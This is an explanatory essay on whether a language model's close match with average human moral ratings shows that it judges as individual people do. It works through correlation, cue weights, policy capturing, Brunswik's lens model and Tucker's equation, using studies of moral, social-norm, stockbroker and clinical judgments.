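# Does matching average human judgments mean an AI shares how individuals judge?

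## Average ratings, correlations, cues and weights

Researchers compare the moral judgments of people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving both the same psychology questionnaires. People and models rate a set of acts on a numerical scale, and the researchers check how closely a model's ratings follow the average human rating of each act. The match is often very close. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 short moral scenarios from 727 Americans. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5 correlated with the human averages at 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.

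A model can match average human ratings without rating as any particular person does, though some readers take such figures as a sign that models share human values. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used data from 555 people in the United States who rated how appropriate various behaviours are in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The ratings of another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, were closer to the group's averages than those of any of the 555 people. The comparison was a little uneven, because the researchers asked the model to predict the average, whereas the people gave their own views. Still, it is odd to call the model's ratings typical of the group when they were closer to the average than every member's.

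Does matching the average human rating show that a model gets from the facts of a case to a rating the way individual people do? Answering that requires a few terms from statistics and the psychology of judgment.

### Rating studies and what a correlation measures

In *Impression formation stimuli*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022) ran a typical rating study. They recruited 400 people online to rate 160 one-sentence descriptions of behaviour, which ranged from gross cruelty through buying bread to selling one's house to help the needy. Each person rated the morality of 40 descriptions on a scale from −4 (very bad) to 4 (very good), with 0 as neutral. Each description's mean rating is therefore the average of about 100 ratings. Setting fire to a community hall at night had a mean rating of −3.67, and forgetting to turn off the bath and flooding the house had a mean rating of −0.41.

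The standard deviation shows how far apart the raters were, which the mean does not. It is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the mean. For the arson it was 0.68. For a person who finds a wallet, takes the $50 in it and leaves the wallet on the floor, it was 1.88, around a mean of −2.35. Part of that contrast comes from the scale, since the arson's mean was close to −4, which left little room for lower ratings. Rater disagreement is the difference between people's ratings of the same item. It may come from carelessness or from different ideas of what makes an act wrong, and the standard deviation alone doesn't show which.

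To compare a model with the group, most researchers compute a Pearson correlation. Write *x*ᵢ for the mean human rating of item *i*, *y*ᵢ for the model's rating of it, and put a bar over each letter for the average across all items. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For each item, the numerator multiplies how far the human mean is above or below its average across items by how far the model's rating is above or below its own average. The product is positive when both are on the same side of their averages. The denominator rescales the sum of these products so that *r* always falls between −1 and 1. The correlation is 1 when the items, plotted with human means on one axis and model ratings on the other, fall exactly on a rising straight line.

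A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still differ from them, because correlation only measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line. Suppose the human means for five acts are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and a model rates the same acts −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1, yet the model has given a neutral score to an act that people consider bad. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result for two OpenAI models, which a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were very high, but the scores differed clearly from the human averages on 52 of the 60 situations. One of the models used only nine distinct scores, while the human averages took 57 different values.

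A correlation can also be high despite some large misses. In the study by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-4.5's ratings correlated with the human means at about 0.94, even though the model rated reading in church 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 9 and the human mean was 6.43. (The researchers suspect that people had hymns and scripture in mind.) With 555 items spread over most of the scale, a handful of such errors hardly changes the correlation. A wide spread of items also makes a high correlation easier to reach, since a judge who could only distinguish between arson, buying bread and charity would already follow the means fairly well.

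The formula contains no individual ratings, only the average for each act, *x*ᵢ. If half the raters give an act −4 and the other half give it 0, *x*ᵢ is −2, just as it would be if everyone had answered −2.

### Cues, weights and policies

Arson and the overflowing bath both damage a building, but their mean ratings differ by more than three points. The obvious explanation is that only the arsonist intended the damage. Psychologists call intention a cue, meaning a feature of the thing being judged that can affect the judgment. *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a 2023 article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, reported a much-cited correlation of 0.95 for an earlier model. It also suggested that moral judgments depend heavily on a few cues: whether someone acted intentionally, whether there was damage, and whether there was a vulnerable victim.

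The arson and the bath cannot show how much intention counts, though, because a fire also does more damage and puts lives at risk. For that, one needs cases in which intention changes and everything else stays fixed. The amount by which a judge's rating then changes is the cue weight. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* defines it as the expected change in the overall rating for each unit of change in the cue. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, write the whole judgment as a weighted sum:

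$$J = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_1 + \beta_2 C_2 + \dots$$

Here *J* is the rating, each *C* is the level of one cue in the case being judged, each *β* is the weight of the cue it multiplies, and *β*₀ is the rating the judge gives when every cue is zero. The full set of weights is the judge's judgment policy. If someone's rating drops by three points as harm goes from none to severe, and by half a point as intention goes from innocent to malicious, harm dominates their policy. This way of describing judges owes much to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) recounts that he used it to study how individuals turn information into clinical judgments.

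A policy describes how a judge's ratings change with the cues, without assuming that the judge computes a weighted sum mentally. Weighted sums describe judgments fairly well. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work in which they fitted human judgments closely, and in which even people with long experience of a task differed substantially in their weights. But they are still approximations. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, participants rated how permissible various acts were, and the researchers varied intention and outcome separately. The mean rating was 5.86 when there was neither bad intention nor harm, 3.48 for accidental harm, 2.32 for a failed attempt to harm and 1.29 for intended harm that occurred. A bad outcome therefore lowered the mean rating by 2.38 points when the agent meant no harm, but by only 1.03 when the agent did.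 A weighted sum with one fixed weight for outcome would miss that difference.

### Harm and intention: an example

Suppose that the scenarios in a rating study differ only in how much harm was done and how far the person intended it. The two vary independently, and every combination appears. Half of the raters consider only harm, and the other half consider only intention. Severe harm lowers an act's rating in the first group by as many points as full malice does in the second, and no rater makes mistakes.

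Take four cases about the wheels of a car:

| Case | Raters who attend to harm | Raters who attend to intention | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic forgets to tighten the wheel nuts, and the car crashes | very bad | not bad | in between |
| A neighbour loosens the nuts out of spite, but the owner notices in time | not bad | very bad | in between |
| A neighbour loosens the nuts out of spite, and the car crashes | very bad | very bad | very bad |
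| A mechanic forgets to tighten the nuts, but the owner notices in time | not bad | not bad | not bad |

A model could match the mean rating in every case by using both cues, weighting harm half as strongly as the first group does and intention half as strongly as the second group does. Yet no rater in the study uses both cues. For the forgetful mechanic whose customer crashes, the model would give a middling score that no rater gave.

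Most participants in the permissibility experiment must have used both cues, because each cue affected ratings too consistently from one person to the next for the group to have consisted of two halves like those in the example. The example does exaggerate a real difference, however. *Mental states*, a research review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), concludes that people differ in whether they attend to a wrongdoer's intentions and in how strongly intentions then count. This difference is clearest in judgments of accidents, because the innocent intention is a reason to forgive and the bad outcome is a reason to condemn. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* reports that people resolve this conflict differently, partly in line with their reasoning ability and cognitive style.

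Societies also differ. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe a study of ten societies that included a story about a man who puts poison in a local water source. People in Los Angeles almost entirely excused him if he had believed the substance was safe, while people in some of the other societies judged him nearly as harshly as if he had known it was poison. Barrett and Saxe argue against concluding that some cultures simply care less about intention, because the same society may weigh intention heavily for theft and lightly for homicide. A person's weight for a cue may therefore hold only for certain kinds of cases.

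### Four claims in one phrase

"The model judges as people do" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another. Wu and Dreher (2026) make a related point in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* about models that stand in for participants in psychology experiments. They treat forecasting an average, reproducing an individual's judgments and reproducing the relations among judgments as separate problems that each need their own test.

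The phrase may mean that the model orders items from worst to best as the average does. A high correlation comes closest to supporting this claim, but does not fully support it. Wu and Dreher asked models to rate the character of a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across these four versions, the ratings of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, correlated with the human means at 0.92. But the model gave almost the same score to the physician who stayed silent (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08), although the contrast between them is central to the story.

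Matching average human judgments may also mean giving the same scores. In the study of everyday norms, GPT-5 followed the pattern of the human means slightly better than GPT-4.5 did, with a correlation of about 0.95 against 0.94. But its scores were off by 0.81 points on average, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was therefore the better choice for predicting which of two acts people think is worse, but not for predicting how bad they think an act is.

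A third meaning is that the model gives the same cues as much weight as people do. Equal scores do not establish this, because if every harmful act in a study is also malicious, a judge who uses only harm and a judge who uses only malice can give identical ratings. The answer also depends on whose weights are compared. In the wheel-nut example, the mean ratings give harm and intention equal weight, as does the model, although no individual rater does.

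Finally, the phrase may mean that the model judges as a particular individual does. Dillion and colleagues tested something close to this in the 2026 study. They gave a model, Llama-3.3-70B, a few basic facts about real survey respondents (sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a town or the countryside) and had it predict each person's answers to questions about family life. Predictions and answers correlated at 0.28. The earlier figure of 0.97 came from a different model and different questions, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure the effect of averaging, but it does show that matching averages well is little guarantee of matching individuals. A model can also match an individual without matching the group. If it perfectly copied one harm-only rater, it would miss the group's mean on every accident.

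These distinctions matter for value alignment, the degree to which an AI system's judgments and conduct fit the human values it is meant to serve, because people use such systems on cases that nobody has rated. Suppose two models do equally well on a test of ordinary wrongdoing, where malice and harm occur together, but one model's ratings depend only on harm and the other's only on intention. A hospital then uses them to sort reports of medical errors, nearly all of them accidents. The first model rates a nurse's slip as harshly as an assault that did the same harm, the second rates every slip as blameless, and the hospital could not have predicted either result from the test. Weller and Barkett describe the general danger as reaching the right decision for the wrong reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, likewise warn that a model that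 agrees with people's verdicts but gives different moral grounds for them may generalize differently to new cases. However, they compared verdicts and grounds on a fixed set of 500 items and did not test new cases.

Views differ on how much evidence is needed to say that a model shares people's judgment. One view is that a close match with the mean ratings of many varied items is already good evidence. Another is that researchers must also compare the cue weights, since different weights can produce the same ratings. The most demanding view is that they must compare the weights person by person, since the average may reflect a policy that nobody holds.

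## The case for treating a match with the average as shared judgment

The best-known evidence that models share people's moral judgments comes from a 2023 article by Dillion and colleagues, who asked whether language models could stand in for people in psychology experiments and had doubted that they could. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, rate 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the mean human ratings. Older models had reached 0.79, and only on the cruder question of whether an act is immoral, which doesn't distinguish lying from murder.

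Before the test, GPT-3.5 saw 16 other scenarios as examples. *how are those ai participants doing anyway* describes a check for whether it had memorised the test scenarios. The researchers gave it the opening words of a scenario, let it write the rest, and compared the result with the real text. The two differed, so word-for-word recall is unlikely. GPT-3.5 had surely read a great deal about similar acts, but that hardly counts against it, since people also learn from others what is wrong.

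For the largest set of scenarios that allowed it, the researchers split the human raters by gender and age. The correlation stayed above 0.93 in every group, so the match did not depend on one sex or generation. (These are still averages, just over fewer people.)

They suggested that the cues that matter most in moral judgments, such as intention and damage, may be easy for a model to detect in a sentence. They expected models to do worse where intuitions conflict, and found two such cases. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

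Dillion and colleagues called the figure "just one anecdote" and advised researchers to let data from models shift their beliefs only slightly. They thought models were most accurate for Western English speakers, and noted that even within the United States most models fail to capture people over 65 and the highly religious. Perhaps the most important caveat, in their view, was that a model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse the many opinions in its training text into one. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that "GPT gives you an average", whereas social psychologists also care about how groups and cultures vary.

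Three arguments support reading more into such correlations than the 2023 article did.

### Averaging removes individual error

Anyone who tests whether a model shares people's judgment has to choose whose ratings to compare it with, and there is a good case for choosing nobody's in particular. A person's rating of an act reflects what they think of the act, but also their mood, a word they misread, or a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Suppose that person *j*'s rating of item *i* is the sum of a part that everyone shares, *s*ᵢ, and an error, *e*ᵢⱼ. The mean rating from *n* people is then

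$$x_i = s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_{ij}$$

If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of *σ*, the last term has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. About 100 people rated the case of the person who takes $50 from a lost wallet, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88. If all of that spread were error, a single rating would typically differ from the shared judgment by almost two points, and the mean by about 0.19. A model that copied one rater perfectly would also copy that rater's errors, which seems undesirable.

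Strimling and colleagues argue that when people rate how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview, they are reporting how they perceive a common norm more than stating a preference. They cite research showing that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments. On this view, the 40 or so people who rated each behaviour are like witnesses to the same event, and their combined account is better than almost any single one.

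The argument is weakest in assuming that whatever people don't share is error. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, separate tasks that have a correct answer from tasks that do not. If radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is present, at least one of them is wrong, whereas people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without anyone being wrong. Everyday etiquette is plausibly closer to the tumour case, because a newcomer can be mistaken about what people find acceptable on a bus. Moral ratings are harder to classify. If one rater attends to harm and another to intention, averaging removes that difference along with errors such as accidental clicks, and *s*ᵢ is then a compromise between the two raters.

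The argument therefore justifies using the mean to test whether a model puts acts in the same order as the group and gives them the same scores, which are two of the claims in the phrase "judges as people do". It would support claims about how people weigh cues, or about individuals, only if most disagreement among raters were error, which a set of means cannot show.

### Success across many varied items

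A crude rule can do well on a few scenarios. Counting violent words, for instance, would separate arson from buying bread, but it would fail on a stolen parking space, and a rule that handled parking spaces would probably fail on something else. Because the 464 scenarios came from five papers with different purposes, a model that used the wrong features throughout would be very unlikely to reach 0.95. It is much more likely that the model responds to the same features people do.

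Later studies made it even harder to match average ratings by luck. Strimling and colleagues paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations, so a judge has to know more than that drinking water is fine and fighting is not. Reading, for example, had a mean rating of 7.89 out of 9 in class but 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. GPT-4.5 reversed the order, rating them 5.29 and 7.64. GPT-5 got the order right, at about 7.7 and 6.7. Both models' ratings followed the means closely across all 555 combinations.

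In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues addressed the worry about familiar material more directly. They rewrote 72 of the old scenarios, changing how much the act harmed or helped, how vulnerable the person affected was, or whether the agent meant it. The new versions were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. GPT-5's correlation of 0.97 covers the old and new versions together, and a correlation that high would be surprising if the model had merely recognised the old ones.

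This argument supports more than the one about error because it concerns the cues a model responds to. A model that did not respond to harm or intention would have difficulty matching average judgments across scenarios in which they vary this much. But a model can respond to a cue without giving it the same weight as people do. It could give harm 50% more weight and still rank most acts in much the same order.

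Something like this seems to happen with loyalty. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares ratings by models from several companies with mean human ratings of a standard collection of moral vignettes, one of the five sources that the 2023 article drew on. The models ranked the different kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely than people, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. The largest gap was for loyalty, which fits GPT-3.5's leniency towards the disloyal coaches. So the second argument gives good support to the claim that models order acts as the average does, some support to the claim that they use the same cues, and little to the claim that they give those cues the same weight as people do.

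### People match the average less well than models do

People match the mean less closely than GPT-4.5 does, yet nobody concludes from a participant's distance from the mean that the participant does not share the community's norms. There seems to be no reason to hold a model to a higher standard. Other models also beat people on everyday norms. When Strimling and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, these models did better than 99.1%, 99.5% and 98.0% of the participants, respectively.

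Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the people had different tasks, and suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too. Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem by having the model rate the items itself. Both compare a model with people on matters of judgment, though not moral ones.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, wanted to know whether a model could tell where an advertisement would fit in a chatbot's answer. They took seven answers, on subjects such as travel and health, and marked 31 places where an advertisement could go. Thirty-six people in China then rated how well each of ten kinds of advertisement would suit each place, which made 310 ratings per person on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 rated the same combinations. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.66 with the mean human ratings. (Spearman's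 version compares the rank order of the items and ignores the distances between them.)

The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with the mean of everyone else's, so that no participant was compared partly with themselves. GPT-5 had a higher correlation with the others' mean than 29 of the 36 participants did. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers train models to reflect people's aggregate preferences, while each person's ratings contain quirks.

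#### Rater equivalence

Beating 29 of 36 people doesn't show how much better the model is than a person. To measure that, Xu and colleagues used rater equivalence, a measure from Resnick and colleagues. It is the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the model's on the same test. To estimate it, one draws a committee of raters at random, averages their ratings, and correlates the result with the mean of the remaining raters. Repeating this for committees of one, two, three and so on gives a rising curve, and the rater equivalence is the committee size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

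GPT-5 matched the average human judgment about as well as the averaged judgments of two raters did. It did better than most individuals, but the average of any three people would usually have done better still, because averaging even a few judgments removes much of the individual error.

The measure varies widely across the examples in Resnick and colleagues. A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters. One that judged the credibility of news events was worth 0.48, so asking one person about slightly under half of the events would have been as informative. Reddit votes were worth 2.39 raters as a guide to which of two images people prefer, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. The result also depends on how the committee's votes are combined. When the researchers used a cruder method, the same Reddit votes appeared to be worth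 11.41 raters, because the committees used for comparison performed worse.

Xu and colleagues tried to improve on two raters by averaging several models, but gained little, probably because the models are less independent of one another than people are. In the study of everyday norms, too, when one model overrated a behaviour, the others tended to overrate it, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. For instance, people gave kissing at the movies a mean rating of 4.57, but all four models rated it above 6, so averaging them could not remove the error.

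#### Sixteen managers and a model

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, report a seemingly more dramatic result. Sixteen practising managers graded ten business decisions written by an AI model on four criteria, such as how well the decision was justified and whether they agreed with it, so each manager gave 40 grades. The managers hardly agreed with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.158 across all 120 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for the same decisions had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean grades.

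But this sets the model against a mean and the managers against single colleagues, and a mean is easier to match because it contains less error. Resnick and colleagues call a very similar comparison misleading and insist that the model and the people face the same panel. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that every pair of managers agreed to the same extent and that all of them spread their grades equally widely. One manager's correlation with the mean of the other fifteen would then be

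$$\frac{15 \times 0.158}{\sqrt{15 + 15 \times 14 \times 0.158}} \approx 0.34$$

The numerator is the sum of the manager's correlations with the fifteen others. The denominator is the standard deviation of the others' summed grades, which increases as they agree more. Claude is still well ahead at 0.715, so the claim that it tracked the consensus better than a typical manager still holds, but its lead is smaller than in the published comparison.

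On the same assumptions, it would take the average of eleven or twelve managers to do as well as Claude. That is far more than the two raters needed to match GPT-5, but much of the difference arises because the managers agreed so little that it takes many of them to produce a stable average. They also gave nearly everything high marks, with means between 4.45 and 4.66 out of 5 on all four criteria, which left little room to rank the decisions consistently. With only 40 grades to compare, none of these figures is precise.

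#### What beating individuals supports

Both 2026 studies support the claim that a model's ranking of items can match the group's average better than most members' rankings do, but they do not show that the model gives the same scores. Claude's grades averaged 3.53 against the managers' 4.58, and fell within one point of the managers' mean only 57.5% of the time. Strimling and colleagues have better evidence on scores, because they measured how far each rating was from the mean. None of the three studies estimated how much weight the model or the people gave each cue.

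This argument does not support the claim that a model judges as a particular person does, and may even weaken it, since a model that is closer to the mean than every person differs from each of them in at least that respect. A defender can reply that the model shares people's values and lacks only their errors. That may well be right for etiquette on buses. But when some people in a group excuse accidents and others condemn them, the model's middle position could just as well mean that it agrees with neither side. Strimling and colleagues do not take the argument that far. They distinguish predicting the average from human-like social understanding.

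## The case for comparing cue weights: the lens model and policy capturing

A researcher can reduce the errors in people's ratings without averaging away the differences in how they judge. If one person rates many cases, regressing their ratings on the cues in those cases estimates how much each cue affects that person's ratings. The errors mostly cancel out across the cases, leaving the person's own way of weighing the cues.

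Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed how much error a formula can remove from a person's judgments. He fitted formulas to clinicians' diagnostic judgments, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians. This held even when he fitted the formulas to a small set of cases and then compared them with the clinicians on new ones.

Researchers in this tradition hold that two people share a way of judging only if they have the same judgment policy. Ratings alone are unreliable evidence of this, because different policies can produce similar ratings, as with the hospital's two models, and people with the same policy may disagree when one of them is careless.

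### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik set out the lens model in the early 1950s, after years of work on perception. He started from the idea that judges often cannot observe what they want to know. A doctor cannot see how active a patient's arthritis is, but can see swollen joints, hear about morning stiffness and read blood tests, each of which is an imperfect sign of the disease. In the model, the state of the world produces many such cues, and the judge combines them into a single judgment, much as a lens gathers light.

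Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, say the advantage of this picture is that it treats the judgment and the true state as two separate functions of the same cues. One set of weights describes how the cues relate to the disease, and another describes how they relate to the doctor's opinion. The more closely the two sets match, the more accurate the doctor's opinions are. Hammond applied the idea to clinicians in 1955. In 1964 he, Hursch and Todd expressed it as a statistical equation, and that same year Ledyard Tucker gave the equation the form that researchers still use.

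Moral ratings can't be checked against an objective result, as a diagnosis can be checked against a blood test. But the mathematics of the lens model also works when a second judge's ratings replace that result, and the analysis then measures how well the two judges' weights match. Hammond and others used the method this way in the 1960s to study conflict, with one person's judgments as the standard for another's. Weller and Barkett have since used it to compare a language model with an organisation.

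### How to capture a policy

Policy capturing takes a lot of a judge's time. Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968) is a convenient guide to the procedure. Slovic applied it to two young stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience.

To choose the cues, he asked one of the brokers, Broker A, for the fewest facts he would need to comfortably make a recommendation about a stock. Broker A picked eleven from a standard type of company report, including the company's near-term prospects, the trend in its profit margin and the ratio of its share price to its earnings. The brokers then saw only these facts. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had insisted on this restriction because a researcher who does not know what information a judge had cannot work out how the judge used it.

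Slovic then gave each cue two levels, such as good or poor prospects, which allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 different companies. That is far too many to rate, so he used 128, selected so that every cue varied independently of the others. In real companies, good prospects and rising earnings tend to go together, and he could not have separated the weights if the cues had done so in his set. Using only 128 companies required assuming that combinations of three or more cues seldom matter.

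Making cues independent can produce invented cases unlike anything a judge normally meets. Brunswik wanted experiments to preserve the natural relations among cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the cues were correlated in every field study they collected, but uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory studies. Slovic checked for this problem by asking Broker A whether any combination of cues would make a company seem unreal, and the broker said none would.

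Written cases also differ from real ones in simpler ways. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, describe a check in which rheumatologists judged patients in the clinic and, some weeks later, written summaries of the same observations. The two sets of judgments typically correlated at about 0.9. Agreement was weaker for ear infections. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* reports that nurses assessing patients' risk gave cues broadly similar weights in written cases and realistic simulations, although experienced nurses relied too much on heart rate in the written cases.

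Each broker rated all 128 companies on a nine-point scale from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy. Broker A spent ten and a half hours on the ratings and Broker B about nine. Having one person rate the whole set is essential. In many studies of moral judgment, each participant rates only some of the items, which is enough to estimate a mean but may be too little to estimate any individual's policy.

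Researchers usually also repeat some cases to find out how much of a person's rating is error. Hoffman had two judges estimate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, then repeat the task several days later. The reliability was 0.876 for Judge 15 and 0.836 for Judge 18. These figures limit how well any formula can predict the ratings, because no formula can predict error. The highest correlation to expect between a formula's predictions and the ratings is the square root of the reliability, about 0.94 for Judge 15 and 0.91 for Judge 18.

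The regression then finds the weights whose predictions come closest to the person's ratings. Judge 15's fitted policy correlated with the ratings at 0.948, which is as high as the errors allow, so a weighted sum captured nearly everything repeatable in them. For Judge 18, the correlation was 0.829. About 18% of the variation remained unexplained after allowing for error, so this judge's ratings had a systematic pattern that a weighted sum missed.

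To compare judges, Hoffman converted the results into relative weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\, r_i}{R^2}$$

Here *β*ᵢ is the weight of cue *i* after putting all the cues and the ratings on a common scale, *r*ᵢ is the correlation between that cue and the ratings, and *R* is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the ratings. The relative weights add up to 1, so each is the cue's share of the variation in the ratings that the formula explains.

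Shares of this kind can exaggerate the differences between cues. When cues are independent, *r*ᵢ equals *β*ᵢ, so a cue that moves the ratings three times as far as another gets nine times its share. Changing a company's prospects from poor to good raised Broker A's rating by 2.17 points, and changing its performance over the past year from poor to good raised it by 0.43, a ratio of about five to one. But the two cues accounted for 33.4% and 1.3% of the variance in his ratings, a ratio of about 26 to one. Slovic found that the differences in points matched both brokers' views of their own priorities much more closely than the shares did. Researchers can compare two judges on either measure, as long as they use the same one for both.

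The last step is to test the fitted policy on cases not used to fit it, because a regression with many cues will also fit some chance patterns. Hoffman's two formulas performed well on new profiles, with correlations of 0.937 and 0.837.

People often describe their own weights poorly, although asking them would be much quicker than fitting a policy to their judgments. Kirwan and colleagues report that rheumatologists' descriptions of their own policies explained only 34% of the variance in their judgments, even when they gave the descriptions after finishing the task. Fitted policies explained 88% of the variance on a new set of patients. Some people also describe their weights better than others. When Slovic asked the brokers to divide 100 points among the eleven cues, Broker A's answers matched his ratings closely, and Broker B's matched less well.

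### Experts who weigh cues differently

Judging by their ratings, Brokers A and B seem to have chosen stocks differently, although A had recruited B for the study because he thought they chose in much the same way. The table shows how many points each broker's average rating rose when a cue changed from unfavourable to favourable.

| Cue | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects | 2.17 | 1.11 |
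| Ratio of share price to earnings | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| Quarterly trend in earnings | 1.49 | 0.42 |
| Trend in profit margin | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| Yearly trend in earnings per share | 0.11 | 2.11 |

The brokers gave the price-earnings ratio almost the same weight. But the yearly trend in earnings, which mattered most to Broker B, had practically no effect on Broker A. Part of the reason is probably that Broker A considered himself a technical analyst, who pays special attention to charts of price and trading volume, while Broker B relied more on traditional indicators such as income and the balance sheet.

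Kirwan and colleagues describe an even closer pair, two rheumatologists in one department who shared the care of their patients. Each judged disease severity in 50 written cases. One gave great weight to the patient's overall assessment, and the other ignored it. The two doctors held quite similar beliefs about how they judged, so talking to each other would hardly have revealed the difference. Similarly, two doctors who diagnosed ear infections would have agreed on more than 80% of cases if both had followed the policies they described, but the policies fitted to their judgments agreed on 58%.

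These differences also lasted. When seven physicians judged identical written cases a year apart, their two sets of judgments correlated at 0.70, only slightly below the 0.76 for repeated cases within a single session. However, policies can shift with training. Over six months, one trainee's weights moved close to her trainer's.

The two brokers and two rheumatologists show that colleagues can have very different policies, but not how often they do. In a larger study, 56 rheumatologists judged whether patients had improved after a year's treatment, and some considered certain patients significantly better while others considered the same patients significantly worse. Some cues appeared in most of the doctors' fitted policies, and others in only some of them. By contrast, *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of general practitioners in Ireland, looked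 for groups of doctors who weighed the signs of severe back pain differently and found only one group, though doctors within it could still have had somewhat different weights.

All these experts were judging matters of fact, where events can eventually prove a person wrong. The weights people give to harm and intention might vary more, because nothing comparable corrects people there, although a common upbringing could make their weights somewhat more alike.

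### An equation for two judges

Two judges can disagree because they weigh the cues differently or because they apply their weights unreliably. Tucker's equation separates these causes. Suppose that both judges rate the same cases, and that a researcher fits a regression on the same cues to each judge's ratings. Every rating is then the sum of a prediction from the judge's policy and a remainder. Regression leaves remainders that have no correlation with the cues, and therefore none with either judge's predictions. The correlation between the two sets of ratings can come from only two places, a correlation between the predictions and a correlation between the remainders:

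$$r = G\,R_1R_2 + C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_2^2}$$

*G* is policy similarity, the correlation between the ratings that the two fitted policies predict. It is 1 when the judges' weights are in the same proportions, even if one judge uses a wider range of the scale.

*R*₁ and *R*₂ measure each judge's consistency, meaning how closely the ratings follow the judge's own fitted policy. A judge can have a low *R* because they were inattentive, or because they used the cues carefully but in a way that no weighted sum can describe, as Judge 18 seems to have done. Repeated cases help to distinguish the two.

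*C* is the correlation between the remainders, which are what the two policies leave unexplained. If the remainders are unrelated errors, *C* is zero. *C* is positive if both judges respond to something the regressions omit. In the experiment on permissibility, for example, a bad outcome lowered the mean rating less when the agent had meant harm. If two people share that pattern and their fitted policies contain only one fixed weight for outcome, their remainders will rise and fall together. The second part of the equation is usually small when both judges are consistent. If *R* is 0.80 for both, it equals 0.36 times *C*.

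Now take a woman who rates moral scenarios very consistently, with *R*₁ = 0.95, and assume that *C* is zero. Her brother has exactly the same policy, so *G* = 1, but he is easily distracted and his *R*₂ is only 0.70. Their ratings correlate at

$$1 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.67$$

A language model rates the same scenarios. Its policy is a little different from hers, with *G* = 0.95, but it applies that policy almost perfectly, with *R*₂ = 0.98:

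$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.88$$

The brother has the same policy as the woman and the model has a different one, but someone who looked only at the correlations would conclude that the model judges more like her than her brother does. The woman's and the model's policies may also differ more than 0.95 suggests. If harm and intention vary independently and equally widely, a judge who weighs them equally and a judge who gives harm twice as much weight as intention have a policy similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95.

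The brother is a fairly typical rater. Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks, in which a typical person made about 88 judgments. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) Average consistency was 0.80. If *C* were zero, two people with identical policies and that level of consistency would correlate at only 0.64, and average *C* was 0.05. The average *G* of 0.81 is weaker evidence about agreement between people, because in these studies *G* compares a judge's weights with the best weights for predicting the facts. *Clinical judgement analysis*, an earlier article by Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues, describes real cases like that of the brother and sister, in which some rheumatologists applied their policies so inconsistently that they disagreed with colleagues whose policies were similar.

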